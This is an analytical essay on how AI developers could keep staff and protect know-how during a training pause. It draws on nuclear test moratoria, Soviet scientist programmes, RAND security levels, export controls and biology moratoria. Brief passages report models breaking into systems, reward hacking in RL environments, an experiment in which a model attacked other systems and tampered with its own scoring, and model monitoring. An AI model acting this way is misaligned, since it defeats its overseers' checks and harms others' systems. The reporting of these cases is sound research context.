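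Ordinary vesting can still discourage criticism, since employees who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested shares. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, colleagues with millions of dollars in unvested shares have reason to be careful about criticizing the company. This would matter in a pause because outsiders may depend on employees to find out whether the company is using the time for safety work. A retention contract could protect critics by continuing to pay anyone the company dismisses for reporting a safety problem. Faster vesting would also protect them, but their colleagues would then lose less money by leaving for a follower.

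## Other work for paused researchers

Retention pay can keep researchers employed during a pause, but not interested or in practice. A developer might do both by redeploying them from paused work to other projects. AI companies have tried this only briefly, but the United States has twice stopped nuclear tests and had to find other work for its weapons designers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research.

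### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States conducted a small underground test two weeks after the first Soviet test, but did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

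President Kennedy concluded that a long standby was impossible, because the best scientists would not concentrate on preparing for nuclear tests that might never take place. Laboratory directors made similar arguments against later proposals for a permanent test ban. In 1978 Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, the directors of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, urged President Carter to keep testing.

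The historical record supports them on test operations. In *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), William Ogle, a senior Los Alamos test scientist, described how hard it was to rebuild an organisation whose people and equipment had moved to other work. Many of the Los Alamos test staff had joined a project to build a nuclear-powered rocket, which ran its first reactor in Nevada in July 1959. But politics also contributed to the delay in atmospheric testing until April 1962, since Kennedy announced his decision to resume it only that March.

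Design work suffered less. Los Alamos ran 35 hydronuclear experiments in 1960 and 1961, in which explosives compressed a bomb core with so little fissile material that the chain reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. These experiments helped designers check that a weapon would not go off by accident, but could not show whether it would work at full power. Some warheads that entered service around the time of the moratorium later proved faulty.

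Livermore cited such faults in the 1980s as a reason to keep testing. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whom members of Congress asked to review the evidence, disagreed in 1987. He found that the problems came mainly from designs that had entered service without thorough testing, and that well-tested designs could be maintained or rebuilt without further tests. Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos throughout the moratorium, had also told Carter in 1978 that the country could maintain its weapons without testing.

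A similar split could occur at an AI developer. Researchers who design small experiments could continue much of their work, while the engineers who keep thousands of chips working together might get out of practice and move to other projects.

### How weapons designers work without tests

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992. Its stockpile stewardship programme provides several partial substitutes for a test. Designers simulate an explosion on supercomputers and check the results against data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. At Los Alamos, a powerful X-ray machine photographs mock bomb cores as explosives crush them. In tunnels in Nevada, scientists study how plutonium behaves under shock, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Livermore uses 192 lasers to compress and heat fusion fuel.

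Designers also use the results each year to help the laboratory directors, who must report whether any problem with a warhead requires a nuclear test. So far the government has not needed one. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2012 that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests as long as it paid for the necessary staff and facilities. The programme has cost billions of dollars a year.

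It did not preserve every skill. When the government began to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead, it needed a classified material known as Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that few records of the process survived and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Los Alamos later explained that the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern equipment removed. The original makers had not known they needed it. The problem helped delay the refurbishment by about a year.

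Weapons designers had kept practising related work since the last test, but the people who made Fogbank had not. Even for the designers, simulations can't fully replace tests, because much of their skill is tacit and the younger ones have never seen a design of their own explode. The goal of stewardship is also easier than that of a paused AI developer, because stewardship maintains weapons that already work, whereas the developer wants its staff to be able to build something better when it resumes.

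### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, wages at many weapons institutes fell sharply or went unpaid, and Western governments feared that the scientists would sell their skills to hostile states. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, often with a foreign partner. Their own government had to approve each proposal before the funders chose which to support. The centre paid the participants directly, so that their institutes could not keep the money. Tens of thousands of scientists took part, many part-time while keeping their old jobs.

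Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The grants may have caused this difference, but funders did not choose recipients at random. Scientists with good Western contacts might have won grants more easily and also been less interested in moving to North Korea. Far fewer scientists ever went than said they would consider it.

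Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) provides stronger evidence on a different question, whether emergency money keeps people in research. In 1993 a foundation financed by George Soros gave $500 each, many months' pay for most recipients, to more than 28,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. To qualify, applicants needed three recent papers in leading journals. Ganguli compared scientists just above that threshold with those just below it, who were probably similar in most other respects. Among these scientists, a grant more than doubled the number of papers they later published and made them more likely to stay in science, and these effects lasted for years.

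Most of the scientists Ganguli studied had not worked on weapons, and they needed money much more than AI researchers do. In 1993, a $500 grant could determine whether a physicist stayed in physics or found work outside science. A paused AI researcher already has a high salary and can usually find another research job.

Civilian projects can also preserve the dangerous skills they are meant to replace. In 2007 the GAO reviewed a separate programme with the same purpose, run by the US Department of Energy. Over half of the scientists on the projects it checked had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction, and officials at some institutes said the money had helped them recruit and keep younger staff. The programme may have strengthened some of the institutes whose staff it was supposed to draw into civilian work.

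The skills may also stay useful to a weapons programme. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency described a foreign expert who had worked for years in a nuclear weapons programme and specialised in using explosives to make tiny industrial diamonds. He was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help with diamond production. The agency said it had strong indications that he also helped Iran develop a way to monitor explosive experiments relevant to a bomb. The man newspapers identified as the expert denied working on nuclear weapons.

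### Why AI researchers are harder to hold

An American bomb designer who disliked the test ban could leave for a university or an ordinary company, but could not lawfully design bombs for a competitor. The law restricts for life what weapons scientists may disclose, and the only other employers that wanted their full skills were foreign governments. An AI researcher in California can resign from a paused developer and do the same kind of work for a follower a few weeks later. The low rate at which weapons scientists joined rival programmes is therefore weak evidence of how many AI researchers would stay.

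The nuclear halts were also mostly mutual. Between 1958 and 1961, an American designer could not have found a Soviet or British laboratory that was still testing. A developer that pauses alone has to compete for staff with companies that still offer the work it has stopped. Redeployment should therefore work better in a joint pause, for the same reason that retention pay would be cheaper.

### Anthropic's transfers in 2026

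Anthropic made its first large transfer of staff in April 2026, before the break-ins by its models came to light. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

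This was a temporary emergency effort, and the 150 were product engineers, who may know much less than researchers about how the company trains its models. Anthropic did not say how many researchers moved. In *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Dey judged the company's overall response to the summer's incidents narrower than OpenAI's slowdown.

A later transfer is closer to what a paused developer would need. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from pretraining, RL and inference. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training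 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

It is unclear how much work stopped. Smaller-scale research continues, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was about to use its staff and chips for later stages, as it would have done anyway. The transfer of senior leaders suggests the pause is more than a routine gap between models, but an outsider can't be sure.

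It is too early to know how many of the transferred researchers will stay. Amodei has said many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and such people may be glad to move to safety work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some candidates give that reason because they think the company wants to hear it. Retention figures a year from now would be better evidence than either man's impression.

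### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety during its August slowdown, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, but it has not published a comparable figure for staff transfers. The slowdown also created a lot of work. Before many of the paused jobs could resume, engineers had to isolate untrusted code, tighten network restrictions and remove shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff who wanted to resume training therefore had a direct reason to do this work well.

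Researchers may be reluctant to move if they doubt that the new team will last. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said his researchers had struggled to get enough compute. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

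### Which skills transfer

Much of the safety work of 2026 needed the same skills as building more capable models. RL researchers know how a model can exploit a badly designed scoring rule, so they are well placed to find such flaws. When Anthropic froze its RL environments in April, it asked their builders to test and repair them, so these researchers did safety work without changing teams or learning a new field. The company found faults, including broken tasks and rewards for cheating, in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those environments only after repairs.

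Inference engineers, who specialize in making models run faster, could probably make monitoring cheaper. OpenAI's monitoring system examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. Reducing that overhead would let the company monitor more for the same money. Pretraining staff can work on alignment, which Anthropic is trying to improve in its models partly by changing the data on which they first train.

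General research ability also carries over. A safety team advertising on Anthropic's alignment blog asks for scientists and engineers with strong experimental skills. But someone who is good at raising a model's test scores may not be good at judging whether it behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. A pretraining researcher would also struggle with more specialised jobs. In July Anthropic was hiring 32 people to prevent misuse of its models in areas such as nuclear weapons, explosives and financial fraud, according to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026).

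### How many people safety work can absorb

Anthropic had already moved dozens of people and is now moving 100 or more, which together come to roughly 3% of its staff. That is a large addition to a research team, but it doesn't show that the company could find useful safety work for everyone a complete halt would leave idle.

Security repairs can occupy many engineers for a while. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. However, AI tools helped greatly in finding them, and most teams in the April effort met their goals within a few months. Keeping people busy during a longer pause would require open-ended research, and newcomers to such research need guidance. Suppose 50 experienced safety researchers can each guide three newcomers. They could take on 150 people, and if the pause idled 500, the other 350 would need different work. Moving whole teams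 with their leaders, as Anthropic appears to be doing in part, might ease the shortage of guidance, because an experienced leader can direct a new project after learning the subject.

Compute is less likely to run short during a pause than in normal times, because stopping training runs frees many chips. A developer could use these chips to make safety work more attractive to researchers who want to run large experiments, though it would have to secure the machines first.

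### Keeping capability skills alive

Safety research can keep researchers in practice at training models. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 RL environments that it knew could be cheated. In simulations, the model attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own scoring, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The researchers had to run RL on a large model for this experiment, which is also how the company makes its models more capable.

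This practice could save the leader time when it resumes. In the earlier model, a leader with a six-month lead that pauses for three months keeps a 3.2-month lead over a self-reliant follower. If its staff then needed another month to work at full speed again, and made no progress in that month, the lead would fall to 2.4 months. Regular use of the training systems would help prevent that loss, as the weapons laboratories' experiments helped their designers.

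But the closer safety work is to the paused work, the more it may advance that work, as repairs to RL environments can. Anthropic says it will assess the safety of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, which implies that its researchers will keep producing them. If they do so throughout a delay, the company could resume with a stock of improvements ready to use, and its next model might arrive less than six weeks late. That would help Anthropic keep its lead but reduce the extra time the delay was supposed to provide for safety.

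A developer could limit this by letting redeployed researchers study existing models but not train new ones. They would add less to capabilities but also get less practice, and they might find the work less interesting.

Redeployment can also increase how much each researcher can leak. Someone who moves from pretraining to checking RL environments learns about a second part of the company's methods, and people working on security may need access to many systems. If they later join a follower, they can tell it about both their old and new work.

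## Compartments, classification and bans on research

An AI developer can reduce what departing researchers take to a trailing competitor by compartmentalizing its research, so that people know only what their own task requires. Governments can impose broader restrictions. The United States makes some nuclear knowledge secret by law, and in 2026 it briefly restricted foreigners' access to two AI models. Some researchers want governments to ban certain AI research.

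### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it and should stop a more capable adversary. The table lists the added measures most relevant to staff talking about their work or leaving.

| Level | Adversary it should stop | Main additions against talk and departures |
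|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, staff screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Review of publications, approval of foreign travel, searches on leaving secure areas |
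| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's support | Government-style vetting, no remote work, no one in more than one top compartment |

Level 1 consists mostly of ordinary computer security. At level 2, managers share sensitive results only with people who need them. When someone leaves, the company cancels their access, collects their devices, has them confirm that they have returned or deleted any company data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality. These steps can't erase what a person remembers, but need-to-know sharing limits how much sensitive information they learn.

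Daily work starts to suffer at level 3. The company gives each compartment a codeword and keeps a list of who may enter it. It bans personal devices and USB drives from research, and uses software to detect employees opening files they don't normally use. Defence contractors already work under similar rules.

At level 4, the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that touch on sensitive work, and staff with the most sensitive knowledge must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. People in powerful roles must take holidays and rotate jobs so that a stand-in may notice any misuse, though the stand-in also learns the job. At level 5, staff may discuss insights only in approved secure rooms and may have to live on site. The RAND study predicts that levels 4 and 5 will fundamentally change how a laboratory operates. Some of their measures may need government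 help.

A follower that openly recruits a paused leader's staff doesn't need a spy agency's resources. The leader's most useful measures are therefore those that limit what each employee knows, and these begin at level 2.

### One request for information

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional company that has found a way to train models with much less compute. A researcher on another team has to decide which training data to collect next, so she needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the data.

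If a researcher wants another team's data recipe and the company has no rules on sharing it, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, she looks it up in a secure internal repository open to every employee. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of how the data affects efficiency but leaves out the recipe.

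At level 3, an authorised researcher writes the summary for the person who requested it, and the transfer system logs the delivery and alerts the security staff. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and her copy contains a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, a security officer checks the answer, and she receives it on a removable drive.

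At level 2 and above, she could leave to join a follower and explain which data suits the method, but not how the method works. The higher levels mainly make it harder for her to get the rest before she leaves.

Compartments also force a follower to hire more people. Suppose a lead depends on five methods. If every researcher knows all five, the follower needs only one recruit. If each researcher knows only one, the follower needs at least five recruits, and about 11 on average if it hires at random. Research leaders weaken this protection because they usually need to know several of the methods.

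### The experts' dispute over cost

The levels draw on the judgment of 20 specialists RAND consulted in 2025. Ten attended a two-day workshop and ten contributed in their own time. They judged which adversaries could use each method of attack and how well each security level would prevent it. RAND then compared the answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

The participants worried most about leaks through people, and they overwhelmingly agreed that measures aimed at staff were critical. They also largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should contain. At the higher levels, some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential.

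Measures that would slow research were the most controversial. Participants generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security had serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified them. RAND lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety, so the researchers who would have to work under these rules had little say.

The earlier model of a paused lead suggests that the value of secrecy depends on how much the follower relies on the leader's research. If the follower is self-reliant, perfect secrecy gains only weeks, which hardly justifies rebuilding a laboratory around it. It gains more than a year against a dependent follower, which could justify a great deal of inconvenience.

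### Why compartments hamper AI research

AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams. A new model design may work best with different data, which may in turn need different training settings. If each team sees only its own part, one may spend weeks on a problem another has already solved, or repeat another's failed experiment. The RAND study describes level 5's ban on working in more than one top compartment as particularly difficult for this reason.

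AI tools can also undermine compartments. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show employees code from a compartment they aren't allowed to enter. The company could give each compartment its own assistant, but each one would have access to less code and be less useful.

A pause should reduce some of these drawbacks. If the largest training runs have stopped, a request that takes a week to clear is less likely to delay anything urgent. But the pauses of 2026 stopped only some research, and they created urgent safety work that crossed team boundaries. For example, a safety researcher may need to know how a model was trained to understand why it cheats. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to new projects would also be hard to carry out under strict compartments.

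A pause also lowers the benefit of compartments. By the time it begins, staff already know many of the methods that put the company ahead, so compartments would protect only later discoveries and details that people had not yet seen. The physical facilities for level 5 can take years to build, so a developer that started on them at the beginning of a six-month pause would finish far too late. Researchers already unhappy about the pause may be more likely to leave if the company also starts vetting their travel and friendships.

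Compartments would therefore help a developer most if it introduced them well before pausing, but that is also when they would slow its research most. Need-to-know sharing is the main exception, because it does little to slow research and a company can start it quickly.

Strict compartments would also make it harder for employees to tell outsiders how the company is using a pause. RAND's level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but employees can't report a problem in a project they know nothing about.

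### Knowledge that is secret by law

A company can dismiss or sue an employee who reveals its methods, but a government can imprison people for revealing secrets. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy. The government can remove information from the category by declassifying it.

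Government information usually becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The government tried to enforce this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article, but about six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the government can constitutionally suppress what private people discover for themselves.

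A similar law for AI would be harder to write. In 1946 the American government controlled most of the country's knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies hold most of the know-how behind advanced AI. Bomb designs have few civilian uses, but the methods that make an AI model more dangerous often also make it a better product. A law that covered every important training method could make much of university computer science secret.

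### Export rules and the order against Anthropic

American export law already applies to private technology. Under its "deemed export" rule, revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, counts as exporting it to that person's country. If exporting a chipmaking process to China requires a licence, an engineer in Texas also needs one before explaining the process to a Chinese colleague who isn't a permanent resident.

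The rule exempts published information. It also doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents, so they could still take a paused leader's methods to an American follower.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for every customer because it could not easily restrict access by nationality.

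The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported workarounds for the models' safeguards, but the company considered these workarounds minor. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

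The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The letter also treated using a model as receiving its technology, although a customer sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code.

Under the department's own guidance, potential access to technology is not a release. This weakens an argument the department might have made, that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to the essay, the case is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because that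 access probably counts as a release.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Mayer Brown reports that the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June the department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

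A paused developer would probably not want this kind of help. While both models were off, followers could not collect answers from them for distillation, but Anthropic also lost the models' ordinary customers. A longer order would have kept foreign staff away from the company's best models, and some of those staff might have taken what they already knew to another employer.

### A proposed ban on research

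Secrecy and export rules limit who learns about a discovery, but they don't stop researchers from making new ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that governments also prevent the discoveries themselves. MIRI believes that AI systems much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead an international halt until developers could build such systems safely, which might take decades.

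The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned scale.

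These limits would gradually stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips at the same rate, from 16 H100s to a single one in about two and a half years. Eventually they might have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong as well as possibly impractical. A sudden advance could leave much less time, since the transformer alone equalled nearly two years of average progress.

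The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or the agreement harder to enforce, but it allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work. Governments would interview these researchers, gather intelligence on them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would suggest that someone had broken the ban.

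Inspections could leak know-how, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. An inspector must know the existing methods to recognise a new one, and each country would learn from a shared list of approved methods what the others use. Countries that are behind could not lawfully use that knowledge for large training runs during the halt, but they could when it ended. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up America's technological lead.

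### Objections to the ban

In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. The order against *The Progressive* suggests that a judge might still allow a ban on sufficiently dangerous knowledge. But a court can identify instructions for a hydrogen bomb more easily than a paper that might improve AI. A ban on certain experiments might be easier to defend than one on discussing them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want the ban to have little effect outside AI, but expect it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

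Enforcement would also be difficult. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors may struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Chip monitoring would miss much of the early research. Many of the pretraining experiments described earlier could have been run on eight H100s, half the number that the draft lets people keep unmonitored. Governments would have to rely on interviews and informers to discover such work, and researchers can have ideas without using any chips.

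The ban would also delay better general-purpose models and any advances in medicine or science they might bring. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that a shorter pause would be enough, could reasonably reject this tradeoff. Safety research might suffer too, because some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more capable, and officials would have to decide whether to allow them.

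Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and control computing facilities. The paper suggests narrow legal powers, international oversight and openness about how governments use these powers. It argues that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of one to ten people.

### The case for letting know-how spread

Fear of concentrated power is also the main argument against keeping AI know-how secret at all. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that freely available models would prevent a few companies from controlling AI, although Meta has since moved away from open release. If several developers can build equally capable systems, customers can leave a developer that abuses its position, and no company or government can easily use AI to dominate the rest. Publishing methods also lets outsiders look for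 faults in them.

Supporters of diffusion answer the risk of criminal use by calling for faster development of defensive technologies, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2023. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reply that some weapons, particularly biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against. If anyone can obtain a model that helps make such a weapon, one malicious group may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

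Barnett and Scher, also at MIRI, rate several possible futures on risks that include misuse by malicious people and "lock-in", such as lasting authoritarian rule.

| Future | Risk of misuse | Risk of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Private development with little regulation | High | Medium |
| A US government project to develop advanced AI first | Low | High |
| An international halt | Low | Medium |

These ratings partly support the case for diffusion, because they give a government project a higher risk of lock-in than today's private competition. They also give a halt no more risk of lock-in than competition, and much less risk of misuse. But they are the judgments of authors who favour a halt. Someone who expected governments to abuse their control of chips and researchers would rate a halt less favourably.

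Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether wide diffusion is good. They note that spreading a technique for medical reasoning has very different consequences from spreading one that makes weapons easier to build. But many insights improve AI in general, and so help with both medical reasoning and building weapons.

Leaks from a paused leader would spread power less widely than open publication. When a researcher takes a secret training method to a trailing company with a huge cluster, one more large company benefits and the public may never hear of the method. That still makes a monopoly less likely. But if the leader paused because its next model would be dangerous in anyone's hands, the leak means a second company could build it sooner.

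## Research moratoria in biology and where the paused work went

Biologists have halted risky or controversial research several times since 1974, sometimes by agreement and sometimes because a government withdrew funding. Some of the work stopped, and some continued elsewhere, with other funders or in secret. The outcome depended largely on who had accepted the halt and what scientists could gain by carrying on.

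### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into bacteria. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might infect people. On 26 July 1974 he and ten other scientists, including James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later said that the whole field observed the pause.

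The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Most were American scientists, and they were terrified of accidentally creating new diseases, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed rules that bound laboratories it funded, but not private companies.

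Conditions in 1974 favoured compliance. Few laboratories could do the work, their scientists shared the fear of an accident, and nobody had a product to sell. Support for the moratorium weakened as the years passed without a disaster. Watson later called it "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of", according to the magazine Distillations. By 1977 the public controversy had left Berg with hardly any time for research.

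In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier of the experiments that NIH allowed. It lifted the moratorium seven months later, after a panel of residents recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions. The halt applied only within the city, so researchers could continue their work elsewhere. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a Harvard biologist, took her experiments to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State and came back when the halt ended. Her colleague Tom Maniatis moved to the California Institute of Technology, partly because of the dispute, and stayed for several years.

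By then several groups were racing to make insulin in bacteria. On 1 March 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that it had accidentally broken the NIH rules by copying the rat insulin gene with carrier DNA that NIH had not fully approved. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public did not find out until that autumn. The published paper described only the repeated work, so outsiders could not have discovered the breach from it.

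Human insulin promised larger rewards. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that whoever produced it first could expect lucrative contracts with drug companies and probably a Nobel Prize, and that critics suspected researchers of taking shortcuts. NIH required work on human genes to be done in the most secure type of laboratory, known as P4. Walter Gilbert of Harvard flew to England in 1978 to comply with the American rules, not to escape them, taking students, junior researchers and what he called a laboratory in a kit. They spent a month in a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British germ warfare establishment, but their attempt failed. DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA* presents the trip as a result of the moratorium, but the moratorium had ended three years earlier.

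The start-up Genentech built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, so the strictest rules did not apply. Its bacteria were producing human insulin in August 1978, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. The rules had held back the team that used the restricted method but left Genentech free to reach the same goal in another way. An agreement that stopped AI developers from using one training method could have a similar effect.

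### Influenza and related viruses

In late 2011, two research teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to a year. The pause was voluntary and did not bind laboratories whose scientists had not signed.

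Journals published both teams' papers in full during the pause, so other scientists could study the methods while the researchers who had developed them were not working on them. When the signatories ended the pause in January 2013, they said that work should resume only in countries that had settled their safety rules. Some foreign laboratories could therefore start again before American ones, because the United States had not yet settled its rules.

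The American government imposed the next pause after a series of accidents at its own laboratories. On 17 October 2014 it stopped new funding for gain-of-function projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them (NIH, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2014). It also ordered a stop to work already under way under government contracts and asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily, according to HHS, the US health department. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted 10 of them.

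The pause lasted just over three years. NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals individually (NIH, 2017). In 2018 reviewers approved two of the influenza projects, led by the same scientists in Wisconsin and Rotterdam who had set off the controversy. The Rotterdam team needed approval because it used American money, so the pause had affected some laboratories abroad.

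There is no good evidence that any of the 21 projects moved to another country to avoid the pause. The most disputed case is the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which studied bat coronaviruses with NIH money received through the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance. NIH decided in 2016 that this work fell outside the pause, and critics still argue that it should have stopped. But the grant began some months before the pause, so this is not a case of halted work moving abroad. Nobody seems to have systematically checked whether other countries took up the halted work, and some transfers could have escaped notice.

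The current restrictions began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere until the government had written a new policy. The order allowed 120 days to write the policy, but it did not appear until July 2026.

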